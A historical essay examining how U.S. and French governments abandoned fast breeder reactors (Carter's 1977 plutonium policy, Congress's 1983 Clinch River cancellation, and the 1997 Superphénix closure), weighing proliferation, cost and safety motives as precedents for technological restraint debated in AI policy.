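# Fast breeder reactor cancellations as a case of restraint in nuclear technology

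## Breeder reactors and Carter's 1977 decision against plutonium fuel

A fast breeder reactor turns uranium-238, the common form of uranium, into plutonium faster than it consumes its own fuel. American scientists working on the atomic bomb raised the possibility during the Second World War. The United States began the first national breeder programme, and Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan and the Soviet Union later started their own (Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues, *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs*, 2010). Their governments expected to build nuclear power on a very large scale and feared that cheap uranium would run out. By 2010 the programmes had cost tens of billions of dollars, and no country had put breeders into commercial use.

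Three decisions mark the retreat from breeder reactors in the United States and France: President Jimmy Carter's 1977 policy against plutonium fuel, the 1983 vote in Congress that ended the Clinch River Breeder Reactor, and the French government's 1997 decision to close Superphénix. People debating whether to slow or stop advanced AI look for past cases of restraint, meaning decisions not to develop or deploy a technology that the deciders could have pursued and had reason to want. Whether the breeder is such a case depends on the deciders' reasons, which included cost, safety and fear of proliferation (the spread of nuclear weapons, or of the means to make them, to more countries or groups).

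### How a breeder works

Natural uranium is 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235. Only uranium-235 is fissile, meaning that its nucleus splits when it absorbs a neutron and releases enough new neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. But uranium-238 can be converted into plutonium-239, which is also fissile and can fuel a reactor or a bomb. When a uranium-238 nucleus captures a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, which decays into neptunium-239 and then into plutonium-239, emitting an electron each time.

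Every uranium-fuelled reactor makes some plutonium this way. The ordinary commercial type, the light-water reactor, runs on uranium enriched to four or five percent uranium-235. Its cooling water also slows the neutrons, which makes uranium-235 more likely to capture them. Uranium-238 captures some of the other neutrons, but too few for the new plutonium to replace the uranium-235 that has fissioned.

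Breeding takes more neutrons than sustaining the reaction alone. Fissile fuel releases an average of η new neutrons for each neutron it absorbs. One of these must go back into fissile fuel to keep the reaction going, and L more escape from the reactor or are absorbed by its steel and coolant. That leaves η − 1 − L neutrons for uranium-238, each of which makes one atom of plutonium. Since the reactor uses up one fissile atom in the process, it breeds only if η is greater than 2 + L. Designers settled on fast reactors because, as Cochran and colleagues explain, fast neutrons striking plutonium-239 release more new neutrons per fission than any other combination of neutron speed and fissile isotope.

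A fast reactor's core also has to contain over 20 percent fissile material, and engineers surround it with a "blanket" of natural or depleted uranium to catch the neutrons that leak out. The core is small for its power, so it needs a coolant that carries heat away very well. Water is unsuitable because its hydrogen slows the neutrons, so nearly all designers chose liquid sodium. The reactor runs below sodium's boiling point of 883°C, so it does not need the high pressures of a water-cooled plant. But sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, and only thin metal separates the two in the steam generators. Neutrons also make the sodium radioactive, so designers add a second sodium loop between the core and the steam generators, which raises the cost.

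The new plutonium is inside used fuel and blanket rods, mixed with leftover uranium and intensely radioactive fission products. The plutonium can be made into fresh fuel only after operators dissolve the rods and separate it chemically, a step called reprocessing. The first breeders also need a starting load of plutonium, which must come from the used fuel of light-water reactors, where it makes up about one percent. A country planning for breeders therefore has reason to build reprocessing plants well before the breeders.

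Reprocessing used fuel from civilian reactors creates a weapons risk because it removes the radiation that protects the plutonium from theft. The standard core of Phénix, a 250-megawatt French breeder, contained 931 kilograms of plutonium, compared with 6 kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb.

Engineers replied that plutonium from power reactors makes poor bombs. Rossin explains in *U.S. Policy on Spent Fuel Reprocessing* that fuel left in a reactor for three to six years accumulates plutonium-240 and other heavy isotopes, whose stray neutrons can set off the explosion too early and make its force unpredictable. Rossin, a former president of the American Nuclear Society, nonetheless accepts that such plutonium can explode, and the United States had tested a device made from it in Nevada in 1962. The objection also does not apply to breeder blankets, which can yield weapon-grade plutonium and which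 France used for that purpose at Phénix.

### The expected shortage of uranium

In April 1944 Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and others met in Chicago to discuss nuclear power. Nobody then knew whether there was enough uranium even for a significant number of weapons, and breeding looked like a way around a shortage. A light-water reactor uses one or two percent of the energy in uranium, while the American breeder programme promised 60 to 70 percent. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency then in charge of nuclear research, made the sodium-cooled breeder its highest reactor priority in 1967. In 1971 President Richard Nixon committed the country to demonstrating one by 1980.

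The Atomic Energy Commission's forecasts made breeders seem urgent. *Fast Reactor Development in the United States* (Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel, 2009) reproduces the commission's 1974 projection that American nuclear capacity would reach about 2,000 gigawatts by 2008. The commission believed that the country's uranium could support less than 1,000 gigawatts of light-water reactors, so breeders would have to supply much of the rest. Actual capacity in 2008 was about 100 gigawatts. The projected capacity would have generated roughly four times as much electricity as Americans used that year.

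The economic case also assumed that breeders would become as cheap to build as light-water reactors within 15 years. The commission kept this assumption until late 1975. By 1977 the estimate was that breeders would always cost 25 to 75 percent more to build.

Uranium later proved abundant, but that was harder to see in the spring of 1977, when an official could still have found support in the uranium market for the old fear of scarcity. Prices peaked in the late 1970s on expectations of a huge nuclear expansion, then fell for decades when it did not come.

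### From India's test to Carter's statement

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it called peaceful. The device used the first plutonium that India had separated for its breeder programme, with American help under the "Atoms for Peace" policy of sharing civilian nuclear technology. Brazil, Pakistan and South Korea had meanwhile contracted to buy reprocessing plants from France and Germany. American officials suspected all three of wanting plutonium for weapons.

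On 28 October 1976, five days before the presidential election, President Gerald Ford announced in his *Statement by the President on Nuclear Policy* (1976) that the United States would no longer regard reprocessing as a necessary and inevitable step in the nuclear fuel cycle. He put off commercial reprocessing at home until there was good reason to think the world could control the risks of proliferation, and he asked all nations to stop exporting reprocessing and enrichment technology for at least three years. He said that avoiding proliferation had to take precedence over economic interests. He left breeder research unchanged, and its planners did not expect a decision on commercial operation before 1986 in any case.

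Carter had made the issue part of his election campaign, starting with a speech at the United Nations in May 1976. As president he went further than Ford. In his *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review* of 7 April 1977, he indefinitely deferred the commercial reprocessing and recycling of plutonium and refused federal money for the unfinished reprocessing plant at Barnwell, South Carolina. He also postponed the date at which breeders would enter commercial use.

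Carter kept a breeder programme but gave greater priority to alternative designs, and he moved research money toward fuel cycles that gave no direct access to weapon-usable material. He planned to expand uranium enrichment and guarantee fuel supplies to other countries to give them less reason to want plutonium. He also proposed an international evaluation of the fuel cycle. He kept light-water reactors in his energy plans and did not mention Clinch River in the statement.

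Some accounts give an earlier date. Cochran and colleagues place Carter's order on 24 March, although the words they quote in their note come from the April statement. Both dates are correct. On 24 March Carter signed Presidential Directive 8, an internal order to his officials, and two weeks later he made the policy public. A copy of the directive accompanies *PRC Option's Paper re Non-Proliferation* (Oplinger, 1980), a memorandum by a member of the National Security Council staff. In the directive, Carter called for a worldwide pause in sensitive nuclear developments. Cochran and colleagues also write that he used it to suspend Clinch River's licensing, but on Clinch River he only told officials to reassess whether the plant was needed. The administration first deferred the project and then tried to end it, while Congress went on funding it.

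### The administration's grounds

Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), examined the administration's reasons two years later. GAO's *The Clinch River Breeder Reactor Project* (1979) lists three:

- Worldwide use of plutonium fuel would lead to the proliferation of nuclear weapons.
- The country would not need commercial breeders as soon as planners had thought, because forecasts of electricity growth had fallen and estimates of uranium resources had risen.
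- Clinch River was technically obsolete, too small and too expensive.

GAO's *U.S. Fast Breeder Reactor Program Needs Direction* (1980) also cited questions about safety and the expectation that breeders would not compete on price for several decades. By then the target date for commercial breeders had moved from 1986 to about 2020.

The auditors disputed most of this. They judged that ending Clinch River "accomplishes very little" against proliferation, that nobody could forecast electricity demand or uranium supply with confidence, and that the breeder was as safe as existing reactors. But they supported the plant on the assumption that the country wanted to keep a strong breeder programme.

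The case for the breeder was already collapsing when Carter made his decision, so it is unclear how much concern about proliferation influenced him. Rossin thinks the economic analyses were decisive. A panel sponsored by the Ford Foundation and run with the Mitre Corporation had advised Carter that reprocessing offered little economic benefit, and that a delay of 10, 20 or 30 years would hardly affect the economy over a century. If plutonium fuel was worth so little, any added risk of proliferation was enough to justify deciding against it. Rossin objects that the modellers discounted future benefits heavily, and that utilities cared less about small savings on fuel than about waste disposal and long-term supply.

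Cochran and colleagues rank the two motives in the opposite order. They describe both presidents' decisions as primarily a response to India's test, and give the declining need for breeders as a further reason. They are not neutral observers, since Cochran and von Hippel had signed a minority report, dated 6 April 1977, to the government's breeder review that argued for alternatives to the plutonium breeder.

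Ford's statement is evidence that fear of proliferation could stop reprocessing even without falling forecasts of nuclear growth. He expected the number of American plants to grow from 62 to between 145 and 160 by 1985, and still put proliferation ahead of economic interests. But this fear did not lead him to restrict the breeder. Carter went further and postponed the breeder as well, after his advisers had told him that the country could wait.

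The administration's public argument later shifted. When Carter vetoed a bill to authorise Clinch River in November 1977, he warned that going beyond the design phase would "imperil the Administration's policy to curb proliferation", as Martinez (2002) recounts in *The Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy, 1977–1981*. In a May 1979 White Paper, the administration argued against the plant on economic and technical grounds, according to GAO's *Comments on the Administration's White Paper* (1979).

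Carter's motive was probably proliferation, and the falling forecasts made it easier to act on because he believed that he was giving up very little. Had the 1974 projection still looked sound, the same policy would have meant abandoning most of the planned growth in nuclear power, and nothing in the record shows that he would have accepted that. GAO's main worry was that the new forecasts might prove too low, in which case the United States would need breeders and lack the industry to build them.

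### The response abroad

The policy's effect on proliferation depended on other governments, since the United States already had nuclear weapons. Ford had conceded that no single nation could control the spread of reprocessing, and that American companies by then supplied less than half of the world's reactor exports. In a March 1977 memorandum, Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, asked, "If reprocessing proceeds abroad, what utility is there in the U.S. foregoing it?" Martinez writes that the administration never adequately answered his question.

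Reprocessing went ahead abroad. By 1980 France and Britain each planned a very large new plant, partly to serve foreign customers. Japan, the biggest customer, was helping to pay for both and wanted a large plant of its own. Oplinger calculated that any one of the three would produce more plutonium than all the world's breeder programmes could use. West Germany had been sending used fuel to the French plant at La Hague since 1973, and it too kept its breeder programme.

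The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a study Carter had proposed, did not change these plans. More than thirty nations took part from 1977 to 1980, and they found no new fuel cycle that would keep the benefits of plutonium without the risk. When the study ended, European and Japanese reprocessing was still among the most critical issues that Carter's staff put before him in *Non-proliferation Strategy for 1980 and Beyond*.

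The three export deals went better for Washington. South Korea and Taiwan had both given up reprocessing before Ford spoke, and he welcomed their decisions in his statement. France withdrew from its contract with Pakistan in 1978. West Germany kept its agreement with Brazil, but the two countries never built the reprocessing plant. Pakistan kept looking for reprocessing and enrichment technology elsewhere, and Carter cut off aid in April 1979. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, he restored the aid and offered Pakistan's military ruler $400 million. In June 1980, Carter approved the export of 38 tons of enriched uranium to India, which still refused to rule out further nuclear tests.

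Rossin concludes that the American example failed. Other countries wanted their plutonium and somewhere to send their used fuel. Some European leaders suspected the United States, with its large reserves of coal, oil and gas, of seeking an economic advantage. The policy also blocked only one way to make a bomb, and an advanced country that wanted weapons had better ones. Rossin argues that the United States could have done more by offering to reprocess other countries' fuel itself, so that reprocessing plants in unstable regions would have no purpose.

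Oplinger had already answered part of this from inside the White House. The concern, he wrote, was that the rest of the world would copy Japan and West Germany, and that both would want to export their surplus plutonium and breeder technology to recover their investment; nobody feared that either would build a bomb. He also thought that Washington had more power than it was using. It lacked control over the fuel it had supplied to Euratom, the Western European atomic energy community, but customers outside Euratom, chiefly Japan, needed American consent to have their American fuel reprocessed at the French and British plants. That requirement covered more than half of the fuel that the new French and British plants could take, and virtually all of the fuel for the Japanese one. He argued that strict refusal, which Carter never tried, would have made all three plants doubtful as businesses.

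Frontline's *Presidential Actions*, a chronology that the American television series published with Rossin's essay, also acknowledges that American pressure affected a number of specific decisions and encouraged opponents of nuclear power abroad. This is a fair reply to the claim that the policy achieved nothing, but it does not show that leading by example worked. South Korea and Taiwan gave way to direct pressure from the United States, on which they depended, before it had deferred anything at home. The example was meant to persuade the governments with the strongest programmes of their own, but they continued those programmes.

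President Ronald Reagan reversed the policy, approving a new directive on non-proliferation and nuclear cooperation in July 1981 and restarting Clinch River's licensing the same year. Frontline dates the formal end of the Carter policy to early 1982, when Reagan also introduced general approvals for reprocessing American fuel in Western Europe and Japan, replacing case-by-case ones. American companies could reprocess again, but none seriously tried.

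Rossin blames Carter for this too, arguing that three years of uncertainty had destroyed the prospects for private investment. That may be part of the reason, since investors had to consider the possibility of another change of president. But the industry was struggling before either president acted. The owners of the first commercial plant, at West Valley in New York, had given up when regulators demanded costly protection against earthquakes, and another company had abandoned a smaller plant without running it. Even Barnwell faced about two years of environmental hearings and needed a waste facility that the government had not yet designed.

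## The Clinch River Breeder Reactor, cancelled by Congress in 1983

Carter tried to cancel the Clinch River project in 1977, but Congress kept funding it. Congress cancelled it in 1983, although Reagan supported it. Between the two decisions, the plant's estimated cost more than doubled and uranium became cheap.

Clinch River was planned as a demonstration plant, meant to show that a technology works at near-commercial size before companies order a series of plants. It would have produced 350 megawatts of electricity, about a third of the output of a commercial reactor. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, was to run the plant, on a bend in the Clinch River at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and buy its electricity. The reactor was to use sodium coolant and a fuel of mixed plutonium and uranium oxides. It would have produced 975 megawatts of heat, about two and a half times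 as much as the Fast Flux Test Facility, a test reactor in Washington State. The planners saw it as a step between that reactor and a full-size commercial prototype.

Nixon made the project a priority in 1971, perhaps for reasons that had little to do with electricity. Sokolski (2019), in *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor*, argues that he wanted jobs, votes and a big-science success to replace the supersonic airliner that Congress was refusing to fund. Sokolski, who campaigned against the plant, relies on the recollection of one man, David Freeman, a Nixon adviser who later ran the TVA. Freeman recalled that Nixon asked the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission whether the breeder would be another supersonic transport, was told it would not, and said he would go ahead anyway. The commission's forecasts had also given Nixon a respectable reason to back the breeder.

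The utilities were partners from the start and committed $257 million plus interest in 1973. The Breeder Reactor Corporation, which represented them, counted 753 electric systems as supporters in its 1980 handbook, *Breeder Basics*.

### The stalemate of 1977–81

Carter suspended the plant's licensing, so builders had no permit to start work on the site. But Congress kept appropriating money despite his veto, and the administration spent about $15 million a month on design and components. Contractors built major parts and put them in storage. GAO's *The Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1979) describes the project as "marching in place" and warns that the money would soon be wasted. Carter complained about the monthly bill in his *Clinch River Breeder Reactor Statement on Action by the Senate*, published by the American Presidency Project, and called the plant "premature, technically outmoded,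 and unnecessary". GAO's auditors asked officials and engineers which parts were outmoded, but none of them could identify any.

GAO doubted that cancellation would slow proliferation because most of the people it interviewed expected other countries to continue with breeders regardless. Many in industry and research thought cancellation would even reduce American influence, because the United States would have no results of its own to trade for information about foreign programmes.

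The administration also weakened its own case. It said it supported a strong breeder programme, and it proposed replacing Clinch River with a design study for a plant of 650 to 900 megawatts, with a decision on construction in 1981. Officials stressed that the study did not commit them to build anything, but paying for the design of a larger breeder made it hard to argue that the 350-megawatt Clinch River plant would push the world toward plutonium.

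By 1978 Carter seemed less attached to the proliferation argument. Several utility executives who met him that June told GAO that he no longer opposed Clinch River on proliferation grounds, although a White House official later said proliferation was still a basic concern. In May 1979 Department of Energy officials told GAO that proliferation was no longer the main reason for ending the project. The department nonetheless protested that GAO had ignored the government's non-proliferation experts. GAO replied that it had consulted the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and that the State Department shared that agency's views.

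Both supporters and opponents treated the plant as a symbol of the country's commitment to nuclear power, which made it difficult for a pro-nuclear member of Congress to vote against it. Industry encouraged this view. A vice president of one large utility told GAO that his company would not take part in any larger plant built in its place. Reactor manufacturers said they might have to lay off or reassign up to 70 percent of their Clinch River staff, and that rebuilding the industry could take 10 to 20 years. GAO found these warnings persuasive, although the companies had an obvious interest in making them.

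### Reagan's restart and the close votes

The project faced opposition in Congress despite Reagan's support. In May 1981 the House science committee voted 22 to 18 against his request for $254 million. The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel kills funds for US breeder reactor* reports that House conservatives opposed the plant as a waste of money. Later that year Senators Dale Bumpers, an Arkansas Democrat, and Gordon Humphrey, a New Hampshire Republican, proposed halving the project's funds. The Senate rejected their amendment by 48 votes to 46, according to *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor* (1981), a record of the vote by the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group.

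The Nuclear Regulatory Commission allowed site preparation in August 1982. Bulldozers began clearing the ground on 22 September, after an appeals court lifted an order that environmental lawyers had won. A week later Senator Humphrey tried to bar all spending on the plant and lost by 48 to 49 (Voteview, *97th Congress > Senate > Vote 862*). In December the House voted to remove the money, but the Senate restored it by 49 to 48. The League of Conservation Voters notes that the final compromise paid for engineering and site preparation but not for construction. Congress also told the Department of Energy to find private investors to reduce the burden on the federal budget.

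### The rising cost

The estimates below include inflation. The first comes from England's *The Clinch River Folly* (1982), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation that Cochran and colleagues credit to Sokolski. The others come from Congress's analysts: the Congressional Budget Office's *Comparative Analysis of Alternative Financing Plans for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1983), the 1979 audit, GAO's *Termination Cost of the Clinch Breeder Reactor Plant Project*, and GAO's interim review (1982).

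| Date of estimate | Total cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | $400 million | England |
| 1972 | $699 million | Congressional Budget Office |
| 1974 | $1.7 billion | Congressional Budget Office |
| 1976 | $1.9 billion | GAO |
| 1979 | $2.6 billion | GAO |
| End of 1980 | $3.2 billion | GAO |
| September 1982 | $3.6 billion | GAO |
| September 1983 | Over $4 billion | Congressional Budget Office |

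The 1972 estimate was based on contractors' proposals and on the assumption that the reactor could replace the boiler in an existing coal-fired power station. It rose to $1.7 billion once engineers had detailed designs. Of the $1.9 billion increase up to 1979, GAO attributed more than $700 million to inflation and $410 million to the stalemate. Carter's delay had therefore added to the plant's cost, which critics later cited as an argument against it.

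Taxpayers bore nearly all of the increase because the utilities' contribution was almost fixed. The utilities' $257 million commitment was 37 percent of the 1972 estimate. By 1983 interest had raised the commitment to about $340 million, less than 9 percent of the new total. The federal share rose from $422 million to more than $3.6 billion, and the government was liable for any further overrun. England quotes an unnamed industry executive who said that utilities supported the project because it cost them "virtually nothing".

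Critics also cited a figure of more than $8 billion, which they attributed to GAO. GAO's September 1982 review had listed costs outside the Department of Energy's $3.6 billion estimate. Interest on the federal money might exceed $3.9 billion by 1994, and the plutonium for the first five years was worth between $143 million and $1.2 billion, though the department had allowed only $10 million for it. Added to the department's estimate, these bring the total to between $7.6 billion and $8.7 billion. But GAO called its findings preliminary and noted that cost estimates do not normally include such interest. The Heritage Foundation's *Clinch River* (1982) nevertheless compared a price of $8.8 billion with the original $400 million, and so probably compared a total that included interest with one that did not. In December, GAO's *Analysis of the Department of Energy's Clinch River Breeder Reactor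 Cost Estimate* (1982) found no basis for questioning the department's latest construction figures.

Even by official estimates, the cost of finishing the plant rose from $1.6 billion in 1979 to $2.2 billion at the end of 1980 and $2.5 billion in September 1983, by which time the project had already spent nearly $1.7 billion. Sokolski recalls drawing a graph for the Senate that showed completion always seven years and at least $2.1 billion away, whether in 1971 or 1983. The dollar figure cannot be right for 1971 in the dollars of the time, because the whole plant was then supposed to cost $400 million, but it is close for the last three years.

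### The break-even uranium price

A breeder pays for itself only if uranium is expensive enough for the yearly saving on fuel to cover the yearly charges on the extra construction cost:

break-even price = extra capital charges per year ÷ uranium saved per year

Cochran and colleagues calculate that a breeder costing 25 to 75 percent more to build would need uranium prices of $450 to $1,350 per kilogram, in 2006 dollars. They converted this range from a 1979 article that gave $60 to $180 per pound of uranium oxide in 1976 dollars, multiplying by 2.59 for the pounds of oxide per kilogram of uranium and by about 2.9 for inflation.

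To illustrate the division, suppose that a 1,000-megawatt light-water reactor costs $3 billion to build, that its owner pays 12 percent of that cost each year in capital charges, and that a breeder of the same size would save 200,000 kilograms of uranium a year.

- A breeder costing 25 percent more needs an extra $750 million. The yearly charge is $90 million, and dividing by 200,000 kilograms gives $450 per kilogram.
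- A breeder costing 75 percent more needs an extra $2.25 billion. The yearly charge is $270 million, and the break-even price is $1,350 per kilogram.

Other inputs could give the same range, and these leave out the large extra cost of making and reprocessing plutonium fuel. Cochran and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Matthew Bunn and others in which the breeder cost only $200 per kilowatt more to build, but the break-even price was $340 per kilogram. With the charge rate and uranium saving assumed above, the extra construction cost would explain only about $120 of that.

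Estimates from the time of the votes also put the uranium price at which the breeder would break even well above the expected price. *Perils of Clinch River* (1982), a news report in *Science*, gives break-even prices of $120 to $280 per pound from recent studies. The Department of Energy, which was building the plant, expected uranium to cost $48 per pound in 1995. England averaged three estimates from a government contract study and got a break-even price nearly 18 times the price at the time. The break-even prices were so high because fuel made up only 10 to 20 percent of the cost of electricity from a light-water reactor, so even a large rise in the uranium price would do little to make the breeder competitive.

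### The vote of 26 October 1983

The Department of Energy responded to Congress's demand for private funding with a plan from the Breeder Reactor Corporation. The government would provide $1.5 billion of the $2.5 billion still needed, and the utilities would provide the $175 million they already owed. Private lenders would supply $675 million and investors $150 million. In 1990 the investors would repay the lenders by issuing about $1.04 billion in government-guaranteed bonds.

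The Congressional Budget Office found that the plan carried "virtually no risks" for the new investors, who could expect an after-tax return of about 37 percent. The plan would reduce federal spending until 1990, but over the plant's life it would cost the government $248 million more, in present value, than paying for construction directly. The government would in effect be borrowing at a higher rate than it paid on its own debt. Sokolski writes that the plan raised costs even on the most conservative assumptions. This slightly overstates the finding, because the plan was $59 million cheaper in one of the office's six alternative cases, though only because that case assumed TVA would buy power below the market price under direct funding but not under the private plan.

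Supporters put $1.5 billion into a spending bill to fund the project for the rest of the decade. Humphrey attacked it in the Senate on 26 October (Congressional Record, 1983). He said that he, like most conservatives, had once supported the plant, but told them that "you do not have to support everything radioactive to be conservative". He argued that breeder research would continue without Clinch River, and that the bill would end Congress's yearly control over the project's money. He also read out evidence from conservative sources. A Heritage memorandum compared the plan to the bonds of the Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of utilities that had just defaulted on $2.25 billion of nuclear debt, and the *Wall Street Journal* opposed the reactor on economic grounds.

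The Senate voted 56 to 40 for Humphrey's motion to set aside the funding. The League of Conservation Voters' *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor* (1983) dates the vote to 26 October, which matches the official record of the debate. Cochran and colleagues give 23 October, but that was a Sunday. The year's regular energy bill had no money for the plant either, so the vote ended the project. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the licensing case on 15 December.

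Sokolski gives much of the credit to the Heritage Foundation, which had supported the plant until he went to work there in 1981. Its research director asked him why he was testifying against Clinch River. Sokolski replied by asking why Heritage wanted the country's most expensive public-works project in the home state of Howard Baker, the Senate majority leader, whom Heritage disliked. Within two days, he writes, the director had ordered a paper condemning the project. Heritage and the National Taxpayers Union then joined environmental groups that had fought the breeder for years. *Science* reported the alliance and the hostility to Baker in 1982, when Sokolski, by then on Humphrey's staff, insisted that wasteful spending was the more important reason. House conservatives were already voting against the plant in May 1981, before Heritage objected.

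He also says that all "16 deciding votes" in the final tally came from former supporters, but 16 was the margin. Opponents numbered 48 in both Senate votes of late 1982 and 56 in October 1983, a net gain of eight, with an election in between.

Sokolski adds that safety concerns lost the project votes. An aide to Senator Pete Domenici, a strong supporter of the plant, told him that the Department of Energy had filmed tests in 1982 in which molten sodium made concrete explode by reacting with the water in it. Protecting the building would have required a steel liner costing hundreds of millions of dollars. According to the aide, department officials showed the film to congressional staff, who were dismayed, word leaked out, and several members changed their votes. Sokolski names neither the aide nor the members, and he dates his meeting with the aide to early 1983, months before the vote the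 film supposedly influenced. The hazard is plausible, but the story is weak evidence of why senators voted as they did.

### Why Congress stopped the plant in 1983 and not in 1977

Cochran and colleagues conclude that proliferation and poor economics did more than safety to end the American breeder programme. Cochran was a declared opponent who had testified to Congress in 1981 for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), but the official documents support him in placing safety last. GAO found that engineers and regulators were broadly confident that they understood the breeder's particular hazards. It even cited the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station as a reason to build Clinch River, arguing that a medium-sized plant was a more cautious step than a large one.

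Of the other two causes, cost was the stronger in 1983. Environmental groups still argued that plutonium from breeders could end up in bombs, but they had argued this for years without winning a majority. Humphrey appealed to undecided conservatives by objecting to wasteful spending, and the financing plan gave them a new reason to oppose the project.

Several things had changed since Carter's presidency. In 1979 GAO cited advice from the National Academy of Sciences to plan on only 1.8 million tons of American uranium, well under half of the Department of Energy's estimate, and to treat the breeder as insurance. By 1982 uranium prices were falling and federal deficits were large. In July of that year, GAO observed that Congress was now comparing the breeder with spending outside energy as well as with other sources of power. Reagan's election probably helped the opponents too. While Carter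 was president, a vote against Clinch River looked like a vote for his nuclear policy. Because Reagan favoured nuclear power, conservatives could now reject one expensive plant without seeming to reject the industry.

Fear of proliferation still contributed indirectly to the cancellation, because it was one of Carter's reasons for stopping the licensing. Under the government's 1976 schedule, Clinch River would have begun operating in 1983. When the Senate voted that October, most of the components were finished or on order, but the builders had got no further than preparing the site.

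## Superphénix, closed by the French government from 1997

Unlike Clinch River, Superphénix was completed, and it had supplied the French grid intermittently for 11 years when the government decided to close it. The plant stood beside the Rhône at Creys-Malville, 45 kilometres east of Lyon, and could deliver 1,200 megawatts, more than three times Clinch River's planned output. As of 2024, it was still the largest breeder ever built, according to Wikipedia's *Superphénix*.

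NERSA, a European consortium led by the French state utility Électricité de France (EDF), owned Superphénix. France held 51 percent, Italy 33 percent, and Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands together held 16 percent, as Cretté notes in *Case study* (2005).

The planners saw the smaller Phénix, running since 1973, as the prototype and Superphénix as the first of a commercial series. In December 1976 André Giraud, head of the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), predicted 540 commercial breeders worldwide by 2000, 20 of them in France. The CEA called Carter's policy against plutonium fuel "totally absurd". The forecast and the quotation both come from *Fast Breeder Reactors in France* (Schneider, 2009). Schneider, an energy consultant who advised the French environment minister's office from 1998 to 2002, had no sympathy for the breeder.

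### Construction and operation

In April 1976 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing's energy council decided to build the plant, and work on the site began at once. The authorising decree followed only in May 1977. About 20,000 people occupied the site in the summer of 1976, and on 31 July 1977 some 50,000 demonstrated nearby. Riot police fired grenades, killing a local teacher, Vital Michalon, and maiming two other people. Three days later the industry minister announced that construction would continue. In January 1982 activists fired five rocket-propelled grenades at the unfinished plant but did little damage.

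The operating record below draws on *Eléments complémentaires à l'audition de la Ministre du 12 mai 1998* (Schneider, Cretté and Ministère de l'Aménagement du Territoire et de l'Environnement, 1998), a memorandum from the environment ministry to a parliamentary inquiry.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1985 | The chain reaction starts |
| 14 January 1986 | The plant joins the grid |
| 9 December 1986 | It reaches full power |
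| Spring 1987 | Sodium leaks from the fuel storage tank, and the reactor shuts down in May |
| 1989 | The reactor restarts without the tank |
| July 1990 | Air gets into the reactor and contaminates the sodium, causing another shutdown |
| December 1990 | Part of the turbine hall roof collapses under snow |
| 27 May 1991 | A court annuls the 1989 restart licence |
| August 1994 | The reactor restarts under a new decree |
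| December 1994 | An argon leak stops it again for about eight months |
| 1996 | It has its best year |
| 24 December 1996 | It shuts down for maintenance and never restarts |

The tank leaked because its designers had chosen the wrong steel. Nobody could repair it, so engineers had to devise a new way of loading and unloading fuel, which took ten months, and getting it approved took another 13. The engineering company had laid off more than half its staff before the leak, and the specialist who ran the tank's database had gone.

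By June 1992 the head of nuclear safety was willing to let the reactor run at 30 percent power once the operator had added protection against sodium fires. The government also insisted on a new public inquiry. In February 1994 it gave up breeding as the plant's purpose, stopped treating electricity as the priority, and turned Superphénix into a research reactor to study the destruction of long-lived nuclear waste.

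### What the performance figures measure

Schneider gives Superphénix a lifetime load factor of under 7 percent. The plant generated 8.2 billion kilowatt-hours between January 1986 and December 1996, which is 6.9 percent of the 119 billion or so it would have generated at its full gross power of 1,242 megawatts for those roughly 96,000 hours. Some accounts give about 14 percent, but those figures are probably based only on the time when the reactor was in operation, which Schneider puts at about half the period.

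Defenders of the plant prefer to cite its availability in 1996, which they put at 95 percent. Availability is the share of time a plant is able to run, at any power level. Superphénix had a planned stop of about six weeks in 1996 and shut down for good a week before the year ended, so it could have run for at most 86 percent of the year. The 95 percent figure must therefore exclude planned stops. The plant produced 3.4 billion kilowatt-hours in 1996, about 31 percent of what it would have produced at full power all year, so it averaged little more than a third of its capacity while running.

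The two sides also disagree about who was to blame for the shutdowns. Contrepoints' *Annexe Arrêt de la centrale de Creys Malville* (2015) counts 54 months of administrative stoppage in 11 years, none of it justified on technical or safety grounds. The environment ministry, then under a Green minister, blamed mainly technical faults before June 1992 and mainly legal and political obstacles afterwards. By its count, the plant had produced electricity in only 28 of the 78 months before that date (26 in another passage).

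The mainly administrative delay was probably closer to the 26 months from June 1992 to August 1994 than to Contrepoints' total. That total roughly equals the 13 months spent approving the new fuel-handling method plus the three years from July 1991, when NERSA wanted to restart, to August 1994. But the 13-month delay followed from a broken tank, and during part of the three years the safety authority was asking for protection against sodium fires. Even the ministry conceded that officials' use of the statutory deadlines had been questionable.

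### The steps to closure

On 28 February 1997 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, annulled the decree of July 1994. The court found that the public inquiry had considered a power station, while the decree had created a research reactor. The ruling did not close the plant permanently, because the conservative government could have held a new inquiry or issued a new decree. An official commission approved a draft decree in April, but the government never signed it, and an early election intervened.

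The Socialists and the Greens were still negotiating when the election was called. Their short agreement called for a new energy policy, including the closure of Superphénix, a moratorium on new reactors and a moratorium on making mixed plutonium–uranium fuel for ordinary reactors. The left won on 1 June 1997, and Dominique Voynet, the Green leader, became environment minister. She later read out the text of the agreement in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de Mme Dominique Voynet* (2023).

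On 19 June 1997 the new prime minister, Lionel Jospin, told parliament that his government would abandon Superphénix. A committee of ministers confirmed this on 2 February 1998, adding that the reactor would not restart even for a limited period. A decree of 30 December 1998 formalised the closure and authorised the first steps of dismantling.

### The cost

Superphénix cost 26 billion francs to build in 1985 money (about $9.5 billion in 2008 dollars), 80 percent more than planned. The CEA calculated in 1986 that each kilowatt of capacity had cost 2.58 times as much as in a light-water reactor. By then the price of uranium had fallen from $40 to $15 a pound, so the plant's fuel savings were worth far less than its planners had expected.

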